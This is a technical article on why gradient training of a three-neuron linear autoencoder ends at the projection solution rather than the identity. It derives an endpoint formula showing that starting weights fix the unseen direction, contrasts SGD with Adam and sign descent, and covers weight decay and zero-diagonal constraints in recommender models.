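# Why gradient training of small networks misses the identity solution, and how the optimiser and starting weights select another

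## The three-neuron experiment and its infinite family of solutions

An artificial neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, in a way determined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired outputs. In autoassociation, the desired output is the input itself.

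Networks trained on this task are usually called autoencoders. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) mentions practical uses for them, such as image segmentation and setting the initial weights of larger networks. Researchers also like the task because the ideal answer is obvious. But when there are few examples and many weights, a great many weight settings reproduce the examples perfectly, and nearly all of them alter other inputs. The training error is zero for all of these settings, so it cannot explain why training ends at one rather than another. A training procedure's preference among solutions with equal training error is called implicit bias.

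Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to reproduce a single 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7. Some networks learned something close to the identity, some returned the same 7 for any input, and a one-layer network produced what looked like white noise for inputs unlike the 7. That one-layer network has more than 600,000 weights, too many to print and look at. Krause and Reimann (2024), in *Items or Relations*, used a network with three input and three output neurons, which has nine weights.

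### The network and the task

The input is a column vector of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). In the three-by-three weight matrix W, the entry wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. The output is Wx, so output i equals wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + wᵢ₃x₃. There is no hidden layer. Krause and Reimann also tried networks that apply a nonlinear function (tanh or the sigmoid) to each output, but only the linear version can be solved completely with short algebra.

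The training set has two items, (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and the network should return both unchanged. Training reduces the loss, which here is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between output and input. The loss is zero only when the network reproduces both inputs exactly.

One solution is to set W to the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each output then equals its own input, for these two items and for any other vector. But two items with three outputs each give only six equations for nine weights, which leaves three degrees of freedom.

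### All the solutions at once

Write W = I + D, where D is the departure from the identity. Then Wx = x + Dx, so W reproduces x exactly when Dx = 0. Take any one row of D, say (d₁, d₂, d₃). The item (1,0,1) requires d₁ + d₃ = 0, and the item (1,1,0) requires d₁ + d₂ = 0. So d₂ and d₃ both equal −d₁, and the row is a multiple of (1, −1, −1). Let m stand for that row. Each of the three rows of D can be a different multiple of m, and if u is the column of those multiples, every zero-error solution has the form

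```
W = I + u·m,   m = (1, −1, −1)

      1 + u₁    −u₁      −u₁
W =     u₂     1 − u₂    −u₂
        u₃      −u₃     1 − u₃
```

The three numbers in u can take any values. The resulting weight settings form the solution family, which is the set of all weight settings with zero training error. The identity solution is the member with u = 0, and the loss does not distinguish it from the others.

The vector m = (1, −1, −1) is at right angles to both training items. A direction in input space at right angles to every training input is called an unseen direction, and the data carry no information about it. In both training items the first number is the sum of the other two, and m·x = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ measures how far an input departs from that pattern. Since Wx = x + u(m·x), the network reproduces any input that fits the pattern, whatever u is, and adds a multiple of u to any input that doesn't.

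One easily checked member of the family has u = (−1, 0, 0). Its rows are (0,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so the first output is x₂ + x₃ and the other two outputs copy x₂ and x₃. It maps the item (1,0,1) to (0 + 1, 0, 1) = (1,0,1) and the item (1,1,0) to (1 + 0, 1, 0) = (1,1,0). Both are correct, although the first output has no connection from the first input. For the input (1,0,0), the identity returns (1,0,0) but this matrix returns (0,0,0).

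Krause and Reimann also treat a second training set, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Here the unseen direction is (1,0,0), so by the same argument the second and third columns of W must match those of the identity and the first column is free.

### The delta rule, SGD and Adam

Training requires initial weights W₀, called the initialisation, and a rule for updating them. Krause and Reimann set all nine weights to 0, set all nine to 1, or drew them at random.

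The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff studied in 1960, changes each weight in proportion to output error times input activity. With t for the target, o for the output and α for a small step size, the textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* has it as Δwᵢⱼ = α(tᵢ − oᵢ)xⱼ. In autoassociation the target is x itself, so for the whole matrix the rule reads

```
W ← W + α (x − Wx) xᵀ
```

where xᵀ is x written as a row. Start from all zeros with α = 0.25. The first item, (1,0,1), produces the output (0,0,0), so the error is (1,0,1), and the four weights that join inputs 1 and 3 to outputs 1 and 3 rise to 0.25. The second item, (1,1,0), now produces (0.25, 0, 0.25). The error is (0.75, 1, −0.25), and the first two columns each change by a quarter of it. After one pass through the data the rows of W are (0.4375, 0.1875, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.1875, −0.0625, 0.25). More passes bring the errors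 as close to zero as one likes.

For a single layer, the delta rule is gradient descent on squared error. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For half the squared error on one item, it is −(x − Wx)xᵀ, and a step of size α against it gives the update above.

What remains open is how many items go into each step. In the notation of *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), with fᵢ for the loss on item i out of n and ∇ for the gradient, the alternatives are

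```
full batch:   w ← w − (α/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(w)
SGD:          w ← w − α ∇fᵢ(w),   with i drawn at random
mini-batch:   the average of ∇fᵢ(w) over a small random subset
```

SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, and the name commonly covers the mini-batch version too. Because the training set has only two items, each step can use either one item, which makes SGD the delta rule with the items in random order, or both, which makes it ordinary gradient descent.

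Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Their letters for these are m and v. Since m already stands for a row, r and s replace them below, g is the current gradient, and t is now the number of the step:

```
r ← β₁ r + (1 − β₁) g
s ← β₂ s + (1 − β₂) g²
r̂ = r / (1 − β₁ᵗ),   ŝ = s / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − α r̂ / (√ŝ + ε)
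```

Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small in the early steps without the correction in the third line. The constant ε keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero when ŝ is tiny. Kingma and Ba suggested α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and the manual page *Adam* for PyTorch, a widely used software library, lists the same defaults today. If all the gradients double, r̂ and √ŝ both double, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of ε. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as far as a weight with a large one, so Adam can take a different path from SGD.

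### Where training ended

Every run that Krause and Reimann report reached zero training error. The table below gives their matrices for the first training set, rounded to three decimals. Each column except the last holds one row of the matrix. The last column gives u, which is the first column of the matrix minus (1,0,0).

| Optimiser and start | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
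| SGD, all zeros | 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667, −0.333 | 0.333, −0.333, 0.667 | (−0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| Adam, all zeros | 0.550, 0.450, 0.450 | 0.500, 0.500, −0.500 | 0.500, −0.500, 0.500 | (−0.450, 0.500, 0.500) |
| SGD, all ones | 0.333, 0.667, 0.667 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.667, 0, 0) |
| Adam, all ones | 0.450, 0.550, 0.550 | 0.052, 0.948, −0.052 | 0.049, −0.049, 0.951 | (−0.550, 0.052, 0.049) |
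| SGD, one random start | 0.637, 0.363, 0.363 | 0.366, 0.634, −0.366 | 0.319, −0.319, 0.681 | (−0.363, 0.366, 0.319) |
| SGD, average over random starts | 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667, −0.333 | 0.333, −0.333, 0.667 | (−0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |

All of them fit the formula, up to rounding. SGD from all zeros reached the projection solution P, which keeps the part of an input that lies in the span of the training inputs (the plane of all their weighted sums) and removes the rest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this as the standard outcome of gradient descent from zero for a one-layer linear autoencoder of any size. SGD from all ones reached a different solution, because its steps cannot change how the starting weights act on the unseen direction. The single random run also missed P, but the average over random starts matches it.

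Krause and Reimann write that, "interestingly", the trivial solution, "the connectivity matrix being the unity matrix, is not found numerically". This is perhaps a little less surprising than they suggest, because training would not reach one point in a three-dimensional continuum by luck. Something would have to steer it there, and the table shows that neither Adam nor SGD does so from these starts. Neither optimiser is consistently closer to the identity, either. The length of u, which measures distance from the identity, is 0.84 for Adam and 0.58 for SGD after a start at zeros, and 0.55 for Adam and 0.67 for SGD after a start at ones.

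The evidence is also thin because Krause and Reimann print no matrix for the delta rule, though they name it among their algorithms, and give no learning rates, batch sizes or run lengths. Adam probably used one training item at a time for some steps. Exchanging neurons 2 and 3 turns each item into the other, so if every step had used both items, a start at all ones would have kept u₂ and u₃ exactly equal, but Adam's values are 0.0522 and 0.0489.

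The paper also contains several slips, which can trip up a reader who tries to reproduce the numbers:

- Its formula for the family has only two parameters, with rows (1−a, a, a), (−b, 1+b, b) and (−b, b, 1+b). That amounts to a = −u₁ and b = −u₂ = −u₃. The restriction comes from a requirement that W respect the exchange of neurons 2 and 3, and zero error does not need it. Krause and Reimann write a three-parameter matrix themselves when they come to the random starts. They count the Adam matrix from all ones among the two-parameter solutions, but with two different values for u₂ and u₃ it needs all three.
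- When they list the parameter values, a and b have turned into b and c, and the second parameter has changed sign. For SGD from zeros they give one third for both, where the formula needs a = 1/3 and b = −1/3.
- An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it off its line. Two eigenvalues of W are 1, for the plane of the training items. The paper has 1 − a − 2b for the third, and it should be 1 − a + 2b, or 1 + u₁ − u₂ − u₃. For SGD from zeros the correct value is 0, as it must be for a projection. The printed expression gives 4/3, which would mean that repeated passes through the network blow some inputs up.
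- The random start is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 in one passage and a standard Gaussian, with variance 1, in another. A uniform draw between 0 and 1 appears as a further option.
- The Adam matrix from all zeros has an entry 0.45004 in its first row, presumably 0.4504 with a zero too many.

Only the confusion over the random start affects the results, because the spread of the random-start solutions depends on that start. Multiplying out the other matrices confirms them, whichever letters are used to label them.

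### Missing data and spare layers

The three numbers in u are free because the training items span only two of the three input dimensions. If (1,0,0) is added to the training set, m·x is 1 for that item, so u must be zero and the identity is the only solution. More generally, a linear layer with d inputs and d outputs, trained on r linearly independent items, has d(d − r) free numbers. The three-neuron network has 3 × 1 = 3. A one-layer linear network trained on the single image that Zhang and colleagues used has 784 × 783 = 613,872, out of 614,656 weights. Solutions with different values for these free numbers give the same outputs on the training set but can differ on new inputs, as the two answers to (1,0,0) showed.

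A network with more than one layer can also have a family of solutions, even when the data cover every direction. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with two linear layers, f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x. The inputs are random vectors that point in every direction, and each target is the input plus random noise. The noise keeps the expected error above zero, so the solutions are the weights that make it as low as possible. Only the identity function achieves this minimum, but many weights produce that function. For any invertible matrix A, the first layer can be A and the second its inverse, because the two multiply to the identity. With one number per layer, 2 followed by ½ gives the same function as 1 followed by 1. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero gives the solution with A = I, which is one of infinitely many.

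This is factorisation freedom, meaning that several layers can divide the computation of one function in many ways. Only the weights differ, and the outputs agree for every input, so no test on inputs and outputs can detect it. Krause and Reimann's linear network has no such freedom because it has a single layer. Two different matrices are then two different functions, so every difference in the table changes the network's output for some input.

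With a hidden layer of three neurons, their network has both freedoms. The product W₂W₁ must have the form I + u·m, where the three numbers in u are free, and that product can be split between the layers in many ways. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the complete solution set for two-layer linear networks of this kind. They divided the input space into directions that occur in the data and matter for the targets, directions that occur but do not matter, and directions that never occur. In autoassociation the second group is empty, because the network has to reproduce everything it receives in training. The freedom due to missing data comes from the directions that never occur. The factorisation freedom arises because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, leaves the function unchanged.

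Braun and colleagues point out that such swaps do not always reach every solution. For example, a first layer equal to I and a second equal to the projection P give the same function as a first layer equal to P and a second equal to I. No invertible Q turns one arrangement into the other, because the unseen direction reaches the hidden layer when the first layer is I but not when it is P.

Nonlinear networks also have both freedoms. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue weight changes that leave a network's output the same for every input. A ReLU neuron outputs its net input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so one can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. One can also split a neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, or add a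 neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. When they trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), random starting weights led to six distinct networks. These fell into two families that solve the task with different functions, so the four training items don't determine the function, just as the two items don't in the three-neuron case.

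## The starting-point view: what the delta rule and SGD leave unchanged

The influence of the starting weights is easiest to see in the second training set that Krause and Reimann used, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The first input is 0 in both items, so the delta rule never changes a weight that comes from input 1. The first column of W therefore keeps its starting value, which is (0,0,0) if all weights start at 0 and (1,1,1) if they start at 1. The other two columns converge to those of the identity, so W becomes the identity only if its first column starts at (1,0,0).

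In the first training set, (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), each input is active in at least one item, so all nine weights can change. However, a combination of the weights in each row stays fixed.

### The endpoint formula

Write wᵢ for row i of W and eᵢ for the error of output i on the current item x. The delta rule changes the row like this:

```
wᵢ ← wᵢ + α eᵢ xᵀ
```

Each change to a row is a multiple of the item, though the multiplier αeᵢ varies between rows and steps. After any number of steps, each row equals its starting value plus a multiple of (1,0,1) and a multiple of (1,1,0).

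Both items are at right angles to m = (1, −1, −1). Let n be this unseen direction written as a column and scaled to length 1, so n = (1, −1, −1)/√3. (In the previous section n counted items. From here on it is this vector.) Then xᵀn = 0 for both items, and a training step has no effect on Wn:

```
(W + α (x − Wx) xᵀ) n  =  Wn + α (x − Wx)(xᵀn)  =  Wn
```

So Wn equals W₀n throughout training. In each row, wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₂ − wᵢ₃ keeps its starting value, however much the three weights change.

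Now suppose that training reaches zero error, and call the final matrix W∞. The projection P leaves out the part of an input along n, and I − P = nnᵀ keeps this remainder. Since W∞ reproduces both items, it reproduces all their weighted sums, so W∞P = P. On the remainder it acts as W₀ did, so W∞(I − P) = W₀(I − P). Adding the two parts gives

```
W∞ = P + W₀(I − P)
```

The data determine the first term and the starting weights determine the second. From a start at zeros the second term vanishes and training ends at P. From a start at ones, each row of W₀ gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when multiplied by m, so the second term has three equal rows (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3):

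```
zeros:            2/3   1/3   1/3
                  1/3   2/3  −1/3
                  1/3  −1/3   2/3

ones:             1/3   2/3   2/3
                   0     1     0
                   0     0     1
```

These are the two matrices that Krause and Reimann report for SGD. The formula needs none of the training settings missing from their paper.

The formula also explains the random starts. If the starting weights average zero, so does W₀(I − P), and the average endpoint is P. We can also use the formula to recover, from a trained matrix, the part of its starting weights that training left unchanged. Since W = I + u·m, multiplying by m gives W₀m = m + 3u. For the random run in the earlier table, this is about (−0.09, 0.10, −0.04). Weights with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically give values of that size. With a standard deviation of 1, the other value given in the paper, the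 chance of three values this close to zero is about 1 in 28,000.

Krause and Reimann print a second random-start matrix, with u = (−0.493, 0.170, 0.210), which gives (−0.48, −0.49, −0.37). These three numbers are far outside the range expected from the narrow Gaussian, but they fit a uniform draw between 0 and 1, which would give each a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. So the two examples probably come from different starting distributions. The printed average can't come from uniform starts, because their endpoints would average u = (−0.5, 0.167, 0.167) instead of the value for P.

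This is a strong case that the starting weights select the solution. The solution family has three free numbers. Training leaves three numbers unchanged, and these completely determine the free ones. The same holds for a linear layer of any size, where training leaves exactly as many numbers unchanged as the data leave free.

### Step size, order and momentum

The formula assumes that training reaches zero error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that many results of this kind are also conditional, because they identify the solution that training reaches if it reaches one. For the three-neuron network, we can check the condition directly.

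Let each step add the delta-rule changes for both items, and let S be the sum of xxᵀ over the two. With D = W − I for the departure from the identity, the step becomes

```
D ← D (I − αS),     S =  2  1  1
                         1  1  0
                         1  0  1
```

S has eigenvalue 3 for the sum of the items, (2,1,1), eigenvalue 1 for their difference, (0,1,−1), and eigenvalue 0 for m. Each step therefore multiplies the departure along these directions by 1 − 3α, 1 − α and 1. For the weights to converge, the first two factors must lie between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2/3. If the step averages the two changes instead of adding them, the limit doubles to 4/3. Above the limit, the weights diverge in the data plane, while the departure along m still doesn't change.

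*Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* (2020) gives the general condition for a linear system started at zero: the step must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. According to the paper's bound on the speed of convergence, the best step is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Here that is ½, which makes the factors −½ and ½, so each step halves the departure in the data plane, and twenty steps reduce it about a millionfold.

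Training on one item at a time works too. With α = ½, an update removes the error on its own item, because each item has squared length 2. But the items overlap, so the update brings back an error on the other item, half as large as the one it removed and of opposite sign. After a pass through both items, a quarter of the error is left. Kaczmarz proposed this special case in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations.

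The order of the items changes the path and the speed but not the endpoint, because every update leaves Wn unchanged and only one member of the solution family has the required value of Wn. Training reaches that solution as long as both items keep appearing and the step is small enough. SGD can also keep a fixed step size here, because at a zero-error solution the gradient is zero for each item separately, so the random choice of item no longer matters. This is not true when the targets contain noise, which is the case the gradient-noise view is based on.

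Ordinary momentum doesn't change the endpoint either. It replaces the current gradient with a velocity, a decaying sum of past gradients. If the velocity starts at zero, its rows are sums of multiples of the items, so it has no component along n. Zhao lists momentum among the things that can change a training path, and it does change the path here. However, a velocity carried over from earlier training on other inputs could push Wn away from its starting value before the velocity decayed.

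The argument also doesn't depend much on the squared error. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes that the gradient lies in the span of the data for a broad range of losses, namely any that depend on the weights only through the linear outputs. If such a loss is zero only when the outputs equal the targets, and training reaches zero loss, the same endpoint formula holds.

A nonlinear function φ on the outputs changes the first term of the formula. The weights must satisfy Wx = φ⁻¹(x), where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that gradient descent from zero reaches a solution of these equations, under conditions that include targets strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof uses an adaptive step size, but their experiments lead them to suspect that a constant one would also work. The rows still change only by multiples of the items, so training still can't correct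 the unseen direction. For a sigmoid and targets of exactly 0 and 1, no finite weights solve the equations, and the weights keep growing within the data plane.

The argument also applies to the first layer of a fully connected network with hidden layers, because that layer receives the raw inputs. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) proves a related result for an autoencoder with one hidden layer. If the rows of the first weight matrix and the columns of the second start in the span of the training data, they stay there, so every output lies in that span. Such a network can't compute the identity if the training data don't span the input space. The result is weaker for a general random start, because the later layers can change how the network uses the first layer's output.

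### The nearest solution, and the smallest one

Textbooks usually put all this in terms of the norm. The squared norm of a matrix, in the sense used here, is the sum of its squared entries. Any member of the solution family can be written as P + vnᵀ, where v = Wn is a column of three free numbers. The two parts are at right angles, so the squared norms add:

```
‖P + vnᵀ‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖v‖² = 2 + ‖v‖²
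```

The minimum-norm solution is P, which has v = 0 and squared norm 2. The identity has v = n and squared norm 3.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, shows that SGD from zero stays in the span of the data and so selects the minimum-norm solution. The update does not generally shrink the weights, though. The start at ones ends at a matrix with squared norm 3, the same as the identity's. From any start, training ends at the member of the family nearest to W₀, because all movement takes place within the data plane, at right angles to the directions in which the family extends. When W₀ is zero, the nearest member is also the smallest. Zhao derives the nearest-solution property for least squares in general.

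*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) rightly credits "only a clever initialization" with the bias towards the minimum norm. The older literature was less clear about this. *Learning in PDP Models* describes a tendency of error-correcting rules to "divide the labor" among the inputs that predict the target. Its example has four inputs and two patterns, (1,1,1,1) with target 1 and (−1,−1,−1,1) with target −1, and the weights converge to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). These are the minimum-norm weights, and the delta rule reaches them when the weights start at zero. If the weights start at (1,0,0,0), the error is already zero on both patterns, so the delta rule never changes them.

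### From Widrow and Hoff to the pseudo-inverse

The delta rule is also called the Widrow–Hoff or least mean square rule. According to the chapter, Rosenblatt studied a slightly different form in 1959, a year before Widrow and Hoff. The main alternative was the Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. For autoassociation from zero weights, the Hebb rule adds up xxᵀ over the items, which gives a multiple of the matrix S.

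S reproduces items well only when they are at right angles to each other. The item (1,0,1) produces (3,1,2), not a multiple of itself, because (1,1,0) overlaps with it and contributes to the output. The delta rule removes this interference by correcting only the error that remains. But both rules add only multiples of the items to the rows, so neither changes how the starting weights act on the unseen direction.

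In the 1970s Kohonen studied linear associators, which are one-layer networks of this kind, and asked directly for the matrix that gives the best recall. The answer uses the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. If X has the training items as its columns and X⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the matrix for autoassociation is

```
W = X X⁺ = X (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ
```

where the second form requires linearly independent items. For the three-neuron task this gives P again. Kohonen also had a use for the complement, I − P, which he called a novelty filter, because it removes whatever fits the stored items and passes on what is new.

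The delta rule, started from zero weights, therefore reaches by small corrections the same network that the pseudo-inverse rule gives in a single calculation. Numerical analysts call these corrections Landweber iteration, which *Over-parametrized neural networks as under-determined linear systems* uses to analyse the early steps of gradient descent. When a linear autoencoder trained from zero misses the identity, it has found the network Kohonen would have computed with the pseudo-inverse.

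### When training does reach the identity

By the endpoint formula, W∞ = I exactly when W₀n = n. That amounts to three equations, one for each row:

```
w₁₁ − w₁₂ − w₁₃ =  1
w₂₁ − w₂₂ − w₂₃ = −1
w₃₁ − w₃₂ − w₃₃ = −1
```

Training can reach the identity from a starting matrix that doesn't resemble it. For example, the matrix with (1, −1, −1) as its first column and zeros elsewhere satisfies all three equations, and training turns it into I. But if the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the probability that they satisfy even one of the equations exactly is zero.

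How far off does training end? Measure the distance between two matrices as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, which for members of the family is √3 times the difference in u. From zeros, W∞ − I = −nnᵀ, and the distance from the identity is exactly 1. For independent starting weights with mean zero and variance s², the three entries of W₀n also have variance s², and the expected squared distance is

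```
E ‖W∞ − I‖² = E ‖W₀n − n‖² = 1 + 3s²
```

With s = 0.05 this is 1.0075, close to the value for the start at zeros. With s = 1 it is 4. With s = 0.05, a little under half of the random starts happen to end nearer to the identity than P is, but on average random starts end farther away.

In a layer with d inputs and r independent items, the expression becomes (d − r)(1 + ds²). If s² = 1/d, a common scale for starting weights, the random part contributes as much to the squared distance as the missing part of the identity. For an input at right angles to all the data, the output is W₀ times the input. This produces the white noise from the one-layer network trained on a single 7, a case discussed under the architecture view.

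There are three ways to make training reach the identity without relying on luck.

Adding the item (0,1,1), like adding (1,0,0) in the previous section, makes the training items span all three dimensions. The new S has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, and every start leads to the identity if the full-batch step is below ½. Any third item outside the plane of the first two would also work, but training is very slow if the item lies close to that plane. With (1, 0.55, 0.55), the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0022. At α = 0.25, halving the departure from the identity takes about 1,300 full-batch steps in the slowest direction, compared with two or three in the direction of the difference between the two original items. The weights of a network that stops training early can therefore still depend on where they started, even when the data determine a unique solution.

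If training starts at the identity (W₀ = I), the error is zero on every item and the weights never move. So the claim that gradient descent does not find the identity holds for the usual starting weights but not for all.

Weight decay usually pulls weights towards zero by adding (λ/2)‖W‖² to the summed loss (half the squared error on each item). In the unseen direction n, each step multiplies Wn by 1 − αλ, so the influence of the starting weights fades. Training ends at a matrix that multiplies the three eigenvectors of S by 3/(3 + λ), 1/(1 + λ) and 0, which is close to P for small λ. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves more generally that, with a small penalty, gradient descent ends near the minimum-norm solution whatever the starting weights. Ordinary weight decay therefore removes the influence of the starting weights, but it leads away from the identity. This can be slow.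 With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.25, half of W₀n remains after 277 steps.

If the penalty is instead (λ/2)‖W − I‖², which requires knowing the solution in advance, the identity makes both the error and the penalty zero. It is then the only minimum, and training reaches it from every start for any positive λ and a small enough step.

### Why designers often forbid the identity

In many applications the identity solution is a nuisance, though so far we have treated it as the ideal answer that training misses. A network that copies each input to its own output has learned nothing about how the inputs depend on one another, and it can't repair a damaged pattern or fill in a missing value.

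Hopfield's 1982 associative memory is an early example. Its neurons repeatedly update their states from one another's outputs, so that a damaged pattern settles into a stored one. Hopfield set the diagonal of the weight matrix to zero, so that no neuron received its own output. A strong connection from a neuron to itself would hold it in its current state, even if that state was wrong.

Recommender systems face the same problem. Each input stands for a film or song and has the value 1 if the user has watched or played it. Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, used a single linear layer to reproduce these inputs and to score the items a user hasn't tried yet. The identity would give all of those items a score of zero. Training might well find the identity here, because the Netflix data Steck used have 463,435 users and only 17,769 films, so they may well span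 all directions.

Steck therefore combined ordinary weight decay with a diagonal fixed at zero. The best weights can then be computed with one matrix inversion. The weight from item i to item j is −Cᵢⱼ/Cⱼⱼ for i ≠ j, where C = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and X now has one row per user.

For the three-neuron task the zero diagonal has a striking effect. It requires 1 + u₁ = 0, 1 − u₂ = 0 and 1 − u₃ = 0, which leaves a single member of the solution family:

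```
W =  0   1   1
     1   0  −1
     1  −1   0
```

Each row now computes one number from the other two, using the rule behind the training items. The first number is the sum of the other two, the second is the first minus the third, and the third is the first minus the second. Steck's formula gives this matrix as λ goes to zero. The starting weights no longer matter, because the constraint fixes all three free numbers. This solution is at distance 3 from the identity, farther than any solution Krause and Reimann's runs reached.

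On a dataset of song plays, Steck's model scored 0.389 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is the best possible score. The best competitor, a deep network, scored 0.316. Steck's model was slightly ahead on Netflix, 0.393 to 0.386, and slightly behind on a third dataset, of film ratings. Steck calls the zero diagonal the most crucial property for accuracy, but the accuracy tables don't isolate its effect because they include no version of the model that differs only in having a free diagonal.

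*Collaborative Filtering via High-Dimensional Regression* (2019) credits the constraint to an earlier recommender called SLIM and notes that later variants dropped it to save computation. It has since become common again. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the usual protection against overfitting towards the identity, though some models only limit the size of the diagonal.

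A gentler method is to hide some inputs at random during training, so that the network must predict them from the others. In *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (2020), Steck showed that this works less well than expected for a linear autoencoder. In the long run, hiding each input with probability p has the same effect as weight decay, with a strength for each input of p/(1 − p) times the sum of its squared values. If the three-neuron network trained with half of its inputs hidden, its diagonal would settle at 0.33, 0.42 and 0.42, so each output would still partly copy its own input. The copying remains because the loss also counts errors on the visible inputs, which copying easily reduces. Steck proved that counting only the errors on hidden inputs removes any benefit from copying. With a separate weight for every connection, the solution then again has a zero diagonal.

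## The update-rule view: why Adam reaches a different solution

The delta rule leaves Wn unchanged because it changes each row of W only by weighted sums of the training inputs. Adam starts from the same gradients, but it divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. The divisor can differ between weights, so the step can have a component along the unseen direction even though the gradient has none.

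When all weights are zero, the gradient for row 1, summed over the two items, is (−2, −1, −1), because input 1 is active in both items and inputs 2 and 3 are active in one each. The delta rule moves the row along (2, 1, 1), which is at right angles to m = (1, −1, −1). Dividing each entry by its absolute value gives (1, 1, 1), whose dot product with m is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Every such step therefore lowers w₁ − w₂ − w₃, which the delta rule never changes.

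If the three divisors had fixed values c₁, c₂ and c₃, training would still leave one combination of the weights in the row unchanged:

```
c₁w₁ − c₂w₂ − c₃w₃
```

This follows because the change in each weight, multiplied by its divisor, is proportional to the gradient, and the gradient is at right angles to m. Training would end at a different member of the solution family, but one that is still easy to calculate. Adam's divisors change during training, so in general no such combination stays fixed, and the endpoint formula for SGD does not apply.

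The second training set is an exception because its unseen direction, (1,0,0), lies along an axis. The weights from input 1 have zero gradients, which stay zero when Adam rescales them. Adam therefore leaves these weights at their starting values, as the delta rule does, and both reach the same solution. Whether Adam's solution differs from the delta rule's depends on how the unseen direction lies relative to the coordinate axes. If we rotated the first training set until its unseen direction lay along an axis, Adam from zeros would also end at the projection solution.

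### Sign descent by hand

Sign descent is an idealised relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount α, using only the sign of its gradient. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two agree exactly on the first step, ignoring the small constant ε, because both of Adam's averages then contain a single gradient and their ratio is its sign. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, they agree on every step.

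In row 1, all three weights start at zero and rise together. Each item has two active inputs, so when each weight equals c, the output is 2c for both items. The target is 1 for both, so the row stops at (½, ½, ½).

In row 2 the targets are 0 for the item (1,0,1) and 1 for the item (1,1,0). The first two weights rise at once. The third has no gradient at first, but as soon as the first weight is positive, the output for (1,0,1) is too large, and the third weight falls to compensate. With α = 0.1 the row goes through

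```
(0.1, 0.1, 0)  →  (0.2, 0.2, −0.1)  →  (0.3, 0.3, −0.2)  →  ...
```

and ends up hopping back and forth close to (½, ½, −½). It settles there if the steps shrink. Row 3 ends at (½, −½, ½) by the exchange of neurons 2 and 3.

The final weights can be calculated directly from any starting weights. Let (d₁, d₂, d₃) be a row of the weights minus the corresponding row of the identity. Training has finished when d₁, −d₂ and −d₃ are equal, and their common value is that row's entry in u. The delta rule keeps the sum of d₁, −d₂ and −d₃ constant, so all three end at their starting average. Under sign descent with very small steps, −d₂ and −d₃ move towards d₁ while d₁ moves towards the average of the other two, all at the same speed. They meet halfway between the largest and smallest starting values.

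Starting from zeros, the three numbers for row 1 are −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −1/3, which gives P, and their halfway point is −½. Starting from ones, the numbers are 0, −1 and −1. Their average is −2/3, but their halfway point is still −½, so sign descent takes row 1 to (½, ½, ½) from either start. For row 2, starting from ones, the numbers are 1, 0 and −1, and both rules give 0. Row 2 then becomes (0, 1, 0), as in the identity, and row 3 likewise becomes (0, 0, 1).

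### How close Adam came to this

Krause and Reimann report an Adam run that started from zeros. Row 2 ended at (0.4995, 0.5005, −0.4996), almost exactly where sign descent ends, but row 1 ended at (0.5496, 0.4504, 0.4504), clearly different from (½, ½, ½).

Full-batch Adam with a negligible ε could not have produced the discrepancy in row 1. When the weights start at zero, the errors on the two items start equal and stay equal, because exchanging neurons 2 and 3 swaps the items. The gradient of the first weight is therefore twice that of each of the others at every step. Its averaged gradient r̂ and its √ŝ are also twice as large, so the factor of two cancels in Adam's update. All three weights take identical steps and must end equal, whatever the learning rate, β₁ and β₂. The same argument applies when the weights start at one. This calculation describes an ideal version of Adam, and the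 reported run departs from it.

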